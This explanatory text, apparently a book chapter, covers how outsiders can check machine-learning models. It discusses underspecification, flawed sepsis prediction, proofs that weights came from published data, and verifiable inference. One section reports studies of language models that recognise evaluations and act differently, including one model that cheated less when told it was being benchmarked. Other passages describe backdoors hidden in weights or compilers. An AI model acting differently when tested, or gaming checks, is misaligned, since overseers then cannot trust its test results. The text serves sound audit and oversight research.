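Models can also agree on the test and disagree elsewhere. Suppose all the lender's past applicants earned £20,000, and two training runs produce the weights (−1, 1, −2) and (0, 1, −0.4). In this group, both models refuse exactly the people with debts of £25,000 or more, so no test on those past cases can tell the models apart. But our applicant, with an income of £10,000 and a debt of £20,000, gets a score of −1 and a refusal from the first model, and a score of 0.2 and an approval from the second.

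Machine-learning researchers use the term underspecification when the code and training data don't settle which of several equally successful rules a model will learn. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google made the problem widely known in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained copies of the same image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The copies did almost equally well on the standard test, but their scores varied much more on pixelated images. Copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease agreed on ordinary test photographs but diverged on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

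Those experiments are old for this field, and current models are much better at recognizing blurred or pixelated pictures. The reasoning behind them still holds because it depends on what a test can distinguish, not on how capable the model is. It also gives testers a reason to insist on the exact weights, because good results from one training run don't carry over to another run of the same code on the same data.

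A well-known failure of this kind involved sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The American health-records company Epic supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that warned staff about patients at risk. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. Their main measure was AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

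At the threshold the hospital used, the model would have raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays and still missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis. Only 12 percent of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Part of the gap between these results and the developer's may be due to the researchers counting sepsis cases differently. Although the model was a statistical formula simpler than a neural network, even someone with the complete formula would have needed the Michigan records to find out how badly it did there.

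### Models that recognise tests

The loan model treats an income and a debt the same way no matter who typed them in. A large language model, however, can detect signs that somebody has staged the situation, such as invented data or an obstacle that seems too convenient, and may then act differently. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. The models' AUROC, here the chance of rating a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among each developer's closed models, the newest did best. The experiment measured how well models can tell tests from real use when asked, not how often they raise the question themselves.

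Some models now usually consider whether they are being tested. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its tests of models before their release. In 96 percent of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A model that considers this possibility may not believe it, and even a model that believes it may not act differently.

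Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. An investigator examined the model's internal activity, and a second model judged whether awareness of a test had influenced a specific choice. The judge found such an influence in 43 percent of the records for Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company does little to estimate how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse than it is.

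Models can behave worse in a safety test than in real use, although one might expect them to behave better when they notice a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how often six OpenAI models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

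Success seems to have depended on how the models interpreted the test's purpose. When they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. When they mistook it for a test of resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, success fell to 22.8 percent. That mistake makes a warning look like a trick to ignore. Hsu and Arnesen then tested the idea directly. Telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose sharply raised success and naming the wrong one sharply lowered it.

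*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 showed the more familiar pattern, cheating less when told it was being tested. The model cheated 34 percent of the time on a task that gave it a tempting way to do so. When the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 also rarely cheated in other tasks built as traps, but it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming test. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

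Not every experiment finds that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they wrote that they were being tested. OpenAI also found that awareness alone changed little. However, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so written remarks are an incomplete sign of awareness.

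A tester can't simply correct for an effect that varies in size and direction between models. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help either. Suppose, as a worst case, that a model recognises 96 percent of its tests and always behaves well in those. Of 3,000 clean tests, only 120 would then be evidence of how it behaves in use, and they would support a failure rate below about 2.5 percent rather than 0.1 percent. AISI didn't find that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, but a tester who sees only the 3,000 passes can't rule it out.

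Evaluators have begun to hold back their conclusions because models may recognise that they are being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often. AISI reported that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 had spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests. It wouldn't conclude that they never would, because it had tried a limited number of scenarios and couldn't rule out that the models had recognised them as tests.

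In OpenAI's comparison, the test scores still helped to rank models, because those that scored better also tended to do better in real work, but the scores did not accurately predict how well each model would do. Records of real use are more direct evidence, but usually only the company that runs the system has them.

People with access to a model's internals can also try to remove its awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. Adjusting its activations then made it behave in the test as it did with real users. Outside evaluators can try this on any open-weight model. Because the adjusted model is not quite the same as the one in use, a failure that appears only after the adjustment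 is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how often the model in use fails.

### When people respond to the model

Even a model that ignores whether it is in a test can become less reliable over time, through feedback like that in predictive policing. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. With the weights (1, 1, −2), it never lends to anyone whose income and debt total £5,000 or more, so next year's records contain no repayments from them. If many of them would have been good borrowers, neither retraining on those records nor testing on them will reveal it, and the model might still get a perfect score on the test.

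Once applicants learn that debt counts against them, some will move a debt into a relative's name before they apply. Their recorded debts then fall while their risk of default stays the same, so a rule that predicted repayment well in last year's data becomes less accurate without any change to the code or the weights.

A hospital model can seem more accurate than it is when it picks up on how staff have already responded to a patient's illness. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Fahad Kamran, Donna Tjandra and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on about 77,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. When they counted only predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, the AUROC was 0.62. When they also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun acting on their own suspicions, the model did about as well as chance.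 The researchers suspected that it was partly picking up on tests and treatments doctors had already ordered. If staff began to wait for an alert before ordering those tests, the model would lose some of the information it depended on.

A successful alert can also look like a mistake in the records. If a nurse responds to a warning with early treatment and the patient never develops sepsis, the file shows an alert but no sepsis. To separate false alarms from prevented cases, the hospital would need comparable patients whose doctors didn't see the alert, which may be hard to justify. The lender can test its model more easily by approving a small random sample of the people the model would refuse, seeing how many repay, and accepting any losses.

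## Checking that the weights came from the published code and data

A lender could publish its training code, its records of past loans and a set of weights, and still have obtained the weights some other way. It might have trained on extra, undisclosed records, or edited the weights afterwards. The files alone wouldn't reveal this because a model's parameters don't by default link back to its training data (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026, *Tracing the Data Trail*).

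This check matters most if the lender has planted a back door, such as a rule that approves anyone whose income ends in four particular digits. Neither tests nor a study of the weights is likely to find it. If outsiders could confirm that the published code and data produced the weights, they would at least know that any back door came from files they can search.

The obvious check is to repeat the training and compare the resulting weights with the published ones. For the loan model, anyone can do the three training steps by hand and get the same weights. A large network is expensive to retrain, and retraining usually produces different weights even with the same code and data.

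### Rebuilding ordinary software

Most software reaches its users as a binary, a file of machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source code. Reading the source doesn't show that the binary came from it. Some projects solve this with reproducible builds, where the same source always produces exactly the same binary. Anyone can then compile the source and compare the result with the published binary bit by bit. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, uses the Linux kernel as an example of software that people can reliably rebuild. The organization's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* adds that even the creators of an AI system find its training hard to replicate.

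A matching binary is only as trustworthy as the compiler that built it. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a compiler with two hidden alterations. When it compiled the program that checks passwords, it made that program accept a secret password. When it compiled a new copy of the compiler, it added both alterations to that copy. Thompson could then delete the alterations from the compiler's source, because the altered binary would put them back at every rebuild. People who read the source would find nothing wrong, and people who rebuilt the software with that compiler would all get the same binary with the same back door.

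David A. Wheeler later developed a defence in which a checker compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the resulting binary with the suspect one. An attacker could escape notice only by corrupting both compilers in the same way.

### What counts as a network's source

To apply this method to a neural network, people first have to agree on what counts as its source. The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, requires developers to release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". It doesn't require them to release all the data, as BigDATAwire (2024) reported.

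The security expert Bruce Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, called the Open Source Initiative's definition "terrible". He argued that it allows secret source code, because training data is how a neural network gets programmed and is therefore its source code. He suggested calling partially open models "open weights". Stefano Maffulli, the Initiative's executive director, replied in the comments that developers must release all the data they can legally share. He asked whether readers wanted open-source AI built on medical data, which privacy law often prevents developers from publishing.

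The two sides define source differently. The Initiative means the form in which people prefer to modify a system, and someone who adapts a model usually starts from its weights and trains them further. Schneier means whatever determines how the system behaves. His definition suits checking where the weights came from, because nobody can repeat the training without the data. Training a "substantially equivalent" model wouldn't confirm their origin either, since a model with a back door and one without could get the same scores on every standard test. But publishing all the data, as Schneier wants, doesn't guarantee that an outsider can reproduce the weights.

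### Why retraining gives different weights

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits. Single precision, a common 32-bit format, keeps about seven significant decimal digits. Near 100 million it can represent only every eighth whole number, so 100,000,001 becomes 100,000,000. The order of a sum can therefore change the result:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

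Training consists largely of long sums. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum among thousands of parallel threads and then combines the partial results. Different types of GPU split the work differently, and delays in reading memory can also change the order of addition. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give an example with the numbers 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. Adding them in that order and rounding to 16 bits gives 23.390625, but adding the 0.2 before the 13.16 gives 23.375. They found that training still diverged between three types of GPU with the same software version, the same random seed (the number that determines all the random choices) and the software's deterministic settings.

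Each difference is tiny, but every training step starts from the weights left by the last, so the differences build up. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) retrained a small image classifier for 78,000 steps from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order. The final weights were about 95 percent as far from the original run's final weights as those of a model trained independently from a different start. Deterministic settings reduced this to 57 percent, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

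An oversight can also keep training from being reproducible. *TabOmics* (2026) introduces models for tables of biological data and comes with the settings and random seeds of the original training runs. Repeating those runs doesn't reproduce the released weights exactly, because the developers hadn't configured their GPUs for exact repetition and had run several stages before setting a fixed value for one of the seeds needed to regenerate the artificial training tables.

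A mismatch after retraining is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty. A dishonest lender can also blame rounding for a difference that came from undisclosed data.

### Checking parts of the training

Jia and colleagues also found that repeating a single step, instead of the whole training, gave almost the same weights, with an error of about 0.1 percent on the same scale. They based a method called proof-of-learning on this result. The trainer regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and records which data it used between checkpoints. To save computation, a verifier repeats only the stretches where the weights changed most, and accepts the record if the resulting weights match the saved ones within a set tolerance.

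The method was mainly meant to settle disputes over who had trained a model. Jia and colleagues argued that faking a record would take at least as much computation as real training, but other researchers then found ways to do it with less, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024). Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) describe two in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. A cheater can pick supposedly random starting weights that are already close to the final ones, or make up training data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction.

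Choi and colleagues' method, proof-of-training-data, requires the trainer to commit to the random seed and the order of the data in advance. It also relies on a model being temporarily better at predicting examples it has just trained on. If the lender says it trained the model on March's loans between two checkpoints, the second checkpoint should do better on those loans than on similar loans that weren't used in training. These tests can add as little as 1.3 percent to the computation used for training.

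The verifier has to see the data and the weights. Choi and colleagues don't claim that their method can withstand every attack, and they say it is nearly certain to miss a change to only a few data points. This is a serious weakness for anyone looking for back doors, because a few examples among billions may be enough to plant one.

Srivastava and colleagues instead made it possible to repeat training exactly on different GPUs. The trainer calculates with extra digits, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded in borderline cases. An auditor who copies those choices gets exactly the same weights. This worked for models with up to 117 million weights.

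The trainer and auditor then compare hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. If their final hashes differ, they compare hashes from halfway through the training, then from halfway through the part where the disagreement began, and so on. In a run of 80,000 steps, 17 comparisons are enough to find the disputed step, which a judge can then repeat. But the auditor has to repeat the whole training first.

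### Open-1B

In September 2026 the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) present it in *OPEN-1B* as the first large language model whose training outsiders can fully audit. Their software library, RepOps, performs every sum in a fixed order on every type of machine. It also makes different processors treat very small numbers the same way and calculates each random number directly from the seed and that number's position in the sequence.

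The data needed a fixed order too. Normally, changing the number of GPUs changes which texts a model trains on together. Gensyn defined the training data as a single stream cut into pieces of 4,097 tokens. The order of the pieces depends only on the seed and the list of files, so adding GPUs changes which machine processes a piece but not its place in the training order.

Gensyn published the data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. An auditor checks a step as follows:

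1. The auditor loads the weights from just before the step and rebuilds the data for it from the stream. If the step falls between two checkpoints, the auditor has to replay the steps since the earlier one first.
2. A single machine does the work of all the original GPUs, one after another, and adds up the results in the same order as the original cluster.
3. The auditor updates the weights, calculates the hash and compares it with the published one.

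In the loan example, an auditor who starts from (1, 1, −2) must get exactly (0.8, 0.6, −1.7) after one step. If the lender had secretly changed the second weight to 0.61, the hashes would differ, and the lender couldn't blame rounding.

The audit software runs on NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors and Apple computers. The full training took 80,957 steps and 27.8 days on 48 high-end GPUs, and would take more than three and a half years on one. Gensyn therefore wants many auditors to check individual steps and together cover the whole run. Engineering problems interrupted the training several times, and Donaghy and colleagues restarted it from earlier checkpoints. They validated each restart by comparing the hashes of the repeated steps, but this was the developer's own check, not an independent one.

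Making the training exactly repeatable slowed it down considerably. On the same 48 GPUs, a standard version of the software processed about five times as many tokens per second as Open-1B's software, and 6.7 times as many when Open-1B's software also calculated a hash at every step, as it did in the real run. At the standard speed, the training would have taken about four days. Partly because of this slowdown, Gensyn trained Open-1B on 400 billion tokens, a tenth of the 4 trillion used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

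### What the audit depends on

A matching hash is very strong evidence about one step, but a single unchecked step leaves a gap in the audit. Gensyn could have replaced all the weights between steps 40,000 and 40,001, and every other step would still replay perfectly. If volunteers performed 80,957 audits on steps they picked at random, they would miss about 37 percent of the steps, or roughly 30,000. Assigning the steps would avoid this, but somebody would have to coordinate the auditors and make sure they were honest. *OPEN-1B* doesn't report how many steps outsiders have checked.

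Thompson's problem also applies here, because every auditor relies on RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues call "proprietary". If the library contained a hidden alteration that affected the training, each replay would repeat it and the hashes would match. A version of Wheeler's defence should work. Another team could write its own software that follows the same rules for order and rounding, and check whether it gets the same hashes. Gensyn also has a commercial interest in the library. According to Gensyn's *Verde*, it wants to run a market for computing power and needs a way to check the work of suppliers it doesn't trust.

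### Checks that keep the data private

A lender usually can't publish its customers' loan records, so it couldn't copy Open-1B's approach. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that lets the trainer keep the data private. A program runs alongside the training, records a fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data at every step, and replays a random 1 percent of the steps. For a model with 2 billion weights, this made training at most 19 percent slower.

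If a trainer tampers with k steps, the chance that the replays miss all of them is 0.99^k. That is 99 percent for one step, 37 percent for 100 steps and less than 1 percent for 500. In Liu and Sharma's tests, which spread the changes evenly over the training, the system caught nearly all attempts to substitute enough data to poison a model. The method works only if the trainer can't forge the output of the recording program, which runs on the trainer's own machines.

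Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for that trust. They show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a lender could in principle prove that it had trained on particular records without showing them. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single run of a finished model, because it takes far more computation and each step depends on the one before. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 inputs.

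Some newer proofs avoid this computation by proving less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) calls its method a proof of training, but it proves only that a model with certain weights gets a stated score on chosen texts. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that the computation needed for this kind of proof doesn't depend on the number of training steps. Because the proof doesn't cover the training process, it also can't show which data produced the weights.

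| Method | What the checker does | Reported cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | repeats the stretches with the largest changes | storage for checkpoints, plus the repeated stretches | others found cheap ways to fake records |
| Proof-of-training-data | tests what each checkpoint has just learned | from 1.3 percent more computation | misses changes to a few data points |
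| Training Witnesses | replays 1 percent of steps during training | up to 19 percent more time | relies on a program on the trainer's machines |
| Open-1B | replays any step exactly | training 5 to 7 times slower | unchecked steps and a shared library |

### What the origin of the weights leaves open

Donaghy and colleagues overstate what their audit shows when they write that it allows people to be "absolutely certain which biases may be present" in the model. A complete audit would show that any bias came from the published data and training method, but someone would still have to find it. Reading 400 billion tokens at 250 words a minute, without a break, would take one person more than 2,000 years. Computers can search the text much faster, but only for patterns somebody has thought to look for. Finding a pattern in the data also doesn't show whether the model learned it.

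The lender's records could also be unfair to begin with, as arrest records can be. Every hash would still match, even though the model had learned from unfair records.

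## Checking that the published model made the decision

Even if outsiders have confirmed that the lender's published code and data produced its published weights, the lender could still decide applications some other way, using an older version, a cheaper model or a loan officer's opinion. Reading, tracing or testing the published files would not expose this. The Government Office for Science raised this problem in 2016. Kroll and colleagues offered an answer the following year, arguing that a decision-maker should create the evidence while it decides, because outsiders often can't reconstruct a decision afterwards.

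### A lottery that anyone could check

Their standard is procedural regularity, the consistent use of one announced rule. It has four requirements:

- The decision-maker uses the same rule for every decision.
- It fixes and records the rule before it knows whom the rule will affect.
- Anyone who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce the decision.
- If the rule uses random numbers, nobody with an interest in the result controls them.

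Kroll and colleagues apply this to the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the US State Department offers permanent residence to 50,000 people a year from countries underrepresented among immigrants. The department groups applicants into six regions by country of birth and randomly orders each group. It then takes a set number of people from the top of each list and checks whether they are eligible.

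Some applicants suspect that the department favours certain people. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors and lax management led the department to announce incorrect results. Publishing the software would not remove the suspicion, because nobody could repeat its random draw. The department also can't publish the list of applicants without invading their privacy, and winners may face reprisals from people who think they secretly worked for the United States.

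Kroll and colleagues' redesign relies on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The department publishes a short code calculated from a file. The code reveals nothing about the file, but if the department later produces the file and a secret number called the opening key, anyone can confirm that it hasn't changed the contents. The lottery would then work roughly like this:

1. Before applications open, the department publishes commitments to its software and to a random number it has chosen.
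2. After applications close, it publishes a commitment to the complete set of applications.
3. A public ceremony, like a televised lottery draw, produces a second random number. The two numbers together determine the seed, from which the software calculates all its random choices.
4. The department announces the winners and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software, run on the committed applications with that seed, selects those people.

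Making the seed from two random numbers is safer than using one, because neither the department nor the people running the ceremony can steer the result alone. Suppose the seed is a single digit, the department has committed to a 4 and the ceremony produces a 7. The seed is the last digit of their sum, 11, so it is 1. The department can't change its 4 after seeing the 7, and the people running the ceremony don't know about the 4.

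The zero-knowledge proof lets the public check the result without seeing anyone's application. It also stops the department from sealing a meaningless file and later refusing to open it, which commitments alone can't do. If somebody challenged the lottery, a court could still order the department to open the commitments and check that the software follows the law.

Kroll and colleagues sketched this system but did not build it. They acknowledge that the department could add invented applicants and, if one of them won, give the place to anyone it liked. Methods from research on secure voting can prevent this, but they add complexity.

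### A receipt for every loan decision

The lender can use the same scheme, with its code and weights as the rule:

1. Before it considers any applications, the lender publishes a hash of its code and weights in a place with a reliable date, such as a newspaper. Each new version needs a new hash.
2. With every decision, it gives the applicant a signed receipt. This contains the model's hash, a commitment to the income and debt the lender used, the score, the decision and any random seed.
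3. The applicant, an auditor or a court can later check that the hash matches the published one, and that this model gives this score for those figures.

The receipt has to use a cryptographic commitment to the applicant's figures, because someone could recover them from a plain hash by hashing each of the roughly one trillion possible pairs of income and debt until one matched. The lender prevents this by including a long random number, the opening key, in the hash and giving the key to the applicant. For a real system, the receipt would also have to cover the prompts, filters and settings around the model. X could publish such receipts to let people check whether it runs the code in its repository.

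Suppose the lender has committed to the weights (1, 1, −2) but secretly uses (1, 1, −3). Our applicant, with an income of 1 and a debt of 2, then scores −8 instead of −5. If the receipt gives the score as −8, anyone who reruns the published model will notice. If the lender writes −5 to avoid this, it has lied about its computation, but the applicant still gets the decision the published model would have made. Similarly, if a loan officer refused the applicant because of their surname, the officer's prejudice changed no outcome as long as every decision agrees with the published rule.

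The lender could also enter a false debt or issue no receipt at all. Applicants can catch both if they check the figures and insist on a receipt. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt is only a statement by the party under suspicion. Other evidence has to show that it is true.

### Replaying a sample

The simplest check is for an auditor to rerun some of the decisions. Suppose the lender used another model for 1 percent of them. The chance that 300 randomly chosen decisions include at least one of these is

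1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

If the lender used the other model for 0.1 percent of its decisions, the chance would fall to 26 percent. The auditor should choose the sample at random after the lender has committed to a complete list of its decisions. Otherwise the lender could prepare honest records for the decisions it knows the auditor will pick.

The calculation assumes that a replay always exposes the other model, but two models often agree. If the lender's cheaper model gives the same yes or no in 95 percent of cases, only one decision in 2,000 would show a mismatch. The auditor would then have a 14 percent chance of catching the lender with 300 replays, and would need about 6,000 to raise it to 95 percent. The receipt should therefore include the exact score, because two models that both refuse an applicant will rarely give the same score to several decimal places.

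Replaying 300 of a lender's million decisions adds only 0.03 percent to the computation. The auditor needs the weights and the applicants' data, so a lender that keeps its weights secret would have to let the auditor see them in confidence. The auditor also learns little about any one applicant's decision from a sample. If the lender used another model for 1 percent of the million decisions, almost none of the 10,000 people affected would be in the sample. A refused applicant should therefore ask for a replay of their own decision, which takes only one run.

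### Why an honest replay may not match

A large language model can give different answers to the same question even with the same weights and no deliberate randomness. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. The researchers set the model to always choose the most probable next token and asked it 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman". It gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

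The most common answer appeared 78 times. An auditor who required a word-for-word match would therefore have rejected an answer that really came from the published model at least 92 percent of the time.

Thinking Machines found that a model's output for the same input varies mainly because the server processes requests in batches of different sizes. The usual explanation is that a GPU adds numbers in an unpredictable order, but repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times gave exactly the same result. When the batch is large, each of the GPU's cores can do all the additions for one request. When it is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits one request's sums among several cores and combines the partial results. This changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding. An applicant's score could therefore depend very slightly on how many other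 people applied at the same moment.

The researchers rewrote the three affected kinds of operation so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time needed to produce 1,000 short texts from 26 seconds to 42. Even with this change, a different GPU or software version can give different results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of GPUs affected answers, especially in models that reason at length, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought. A receipt should therefore record the hardware and software versions.

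If the lender doesn't use such software, the auditor can feed the recorded answer back into the model and check whether each recorded token was the most probable one or close to it. "Queens" and "New" were probably almost tied at the point where the Feynman answers split, so the auditor would accept either. An early difference also doesn't cause later ones, because the model always continues from the recorded text. But a dishonest lender might pass this check with a slightly altered model.

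### Proving a decision without revealing the weights

People can check a cryptographic proof without rerunning the model or seeing its weights. One technique avoids repeating billions of multiplications by checking a random combination of many results instead of each result.

In a simple example, a layer turns inputs x and y into the outputs 2x + y and x + 2y. A server reports that the input pair (3, 3) gave (9, 9) and that (3, −3) gave (3, −3). After the server has committed to these outputs, the checker picks two random numbers, say 5 and 7, and adds 5 times the first input pair to 7 times the second, which gives (36, −6). The layer turns this into (66, 24). Combining the reported outputs in the same way also gives (66, 24), so they pass the check. If the server had reported (9, 8) for the first input pair, the combined output would have been (66, 19), and the check would have failed.

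With 1,000 inputs, the checker would still need to run the layer only once. Proof systems extend this idea so that the checker doesn't have to run the layer at all, and they draw random numbers from such a large range that a false claim has almost no chance of passing. Steps other than multiplication and addition, such as the loan model's max step, need other methods, often lookup tables. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the server also masks the numbers it sends so that they reveal nothing about the weights.

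These proofs used to be far too slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) to prove one token from a model with 7 billion weights. By November 2026, the systems compared in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* took about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token.

That month Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company developed with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for any one token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), preparing the commitment to the weights takes 39 minutes and is enough for about 16 million requests. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar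 qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, while FlashProve would take about nine seconds.

Tomer Solberg of MoonMath.ai published a rival system the same month. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves that the model produced every token of a reply, that it stopped where the reply ends and, if it chooses words at random, that it used the agreed seed. FlashProve doesn't check random choices, and it would accept a reply that the provider had cut short.

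| System | Model | Proving time on one GPU | Size of proof | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | about 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 19 MB | 17 seconds | yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds | no |

FlashProve still needs about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model with ordinary software, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as simply running the model. Whether that is too much depends on the decision. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, so a lender could prove a million loan decisions for about $64,000. For a chatbot that answers 100 million such requests a day, proving them all would cost $6.4 million a day.

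FlashProve's normal setting also suits a lender better than a chatbot, because it proves only the next token after the input, and "approve" or "refuse" can be a single token. But the input is limited to 1,024 tokens, which is too short for many loan files.

### Whole numbers and rounding

A more fundamental limitation of FlashProve and Sable is that, to avoid rounding differences, they prove the calculations of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, whereas companies normally run models with floating-point numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version of Llama 4 Maverick. Every reply had at least one token that differed from the one that version rated most probable. Even an honest provider that runs the ordinary model and tries to prove an exact match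 afterwards would therefore often fail.

A lender could avoid this by making its decisions with the whole-number version. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. The loss in ability seems small, but the lender would need to repeat its own tests because it would be using a slightly different model.

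Song's FlashProve-Next instead leaves the model as it is and allows for rounding. It sets a tolerance for each kind of operation and checks each step against the recorded inputs to that step, so small errors don't build up. In tests on five models, it did not wrongly reject any of 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplications. To save time, it proves only a random sample of the steps. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and might not be caught. Song chose these settings to catch a provider that swaps the whole model. Lowering the share a provider could skip from a half to a tenth makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work. The fastest version still took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

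Other researchers also save time by sampling. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to every intermediate number of a run, then reveals those along randomly chosen paths through the network. Committing to a run of a model with 7 billion weights took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with an older system. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer so that many machines can work on it at once. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only some layers, on models with up to 70 billion weights. A check that covers a random tenth of the layers will miss a change to a single layer 90 percent of the time. Such checks are therefore better at catching a provider that replaced the whole model than one that altered a small part.

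A full proof requires no trust in the provider, but people still have to trust the cryptography and the program that checks the proof. FlashProve's developers proved the security of its protocol in the proof assistant Lean. This guarantee covers a slow reference checker but not the fast one people would use in practice. Help Net Security reports that both checkers gave the same result on every test proof.

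If the weights are secret, a proof shows only that the reply came from whatever model the provider committed to. Someone who has examined the weights must confirm that the commitment belongs to the right model. The notes from *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, describe this as a useful job for auditors. An auditor who had tested a version of a model could then tell whether the company was still running that version.

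### Chips that vouch for their software

A lender can also run its model on a processor designed to report which software it is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with this key. An outsider uses the manufacturer's public key to check the signature and compares the hash with that of the published software. This is called attestation. If the attested software hashes the weights before using them, the outsider can check those too.

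Attestation doesn't require anyone to rerun the model or prove each multiplication. The main drawback is that the lender must use suitable chips, and Song notes that the method doesn't extend to some of the specialised AI chips made by Google and Amazon. AI developers have their own reasons to want this kind of protection. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to secure both model weights and users' data.

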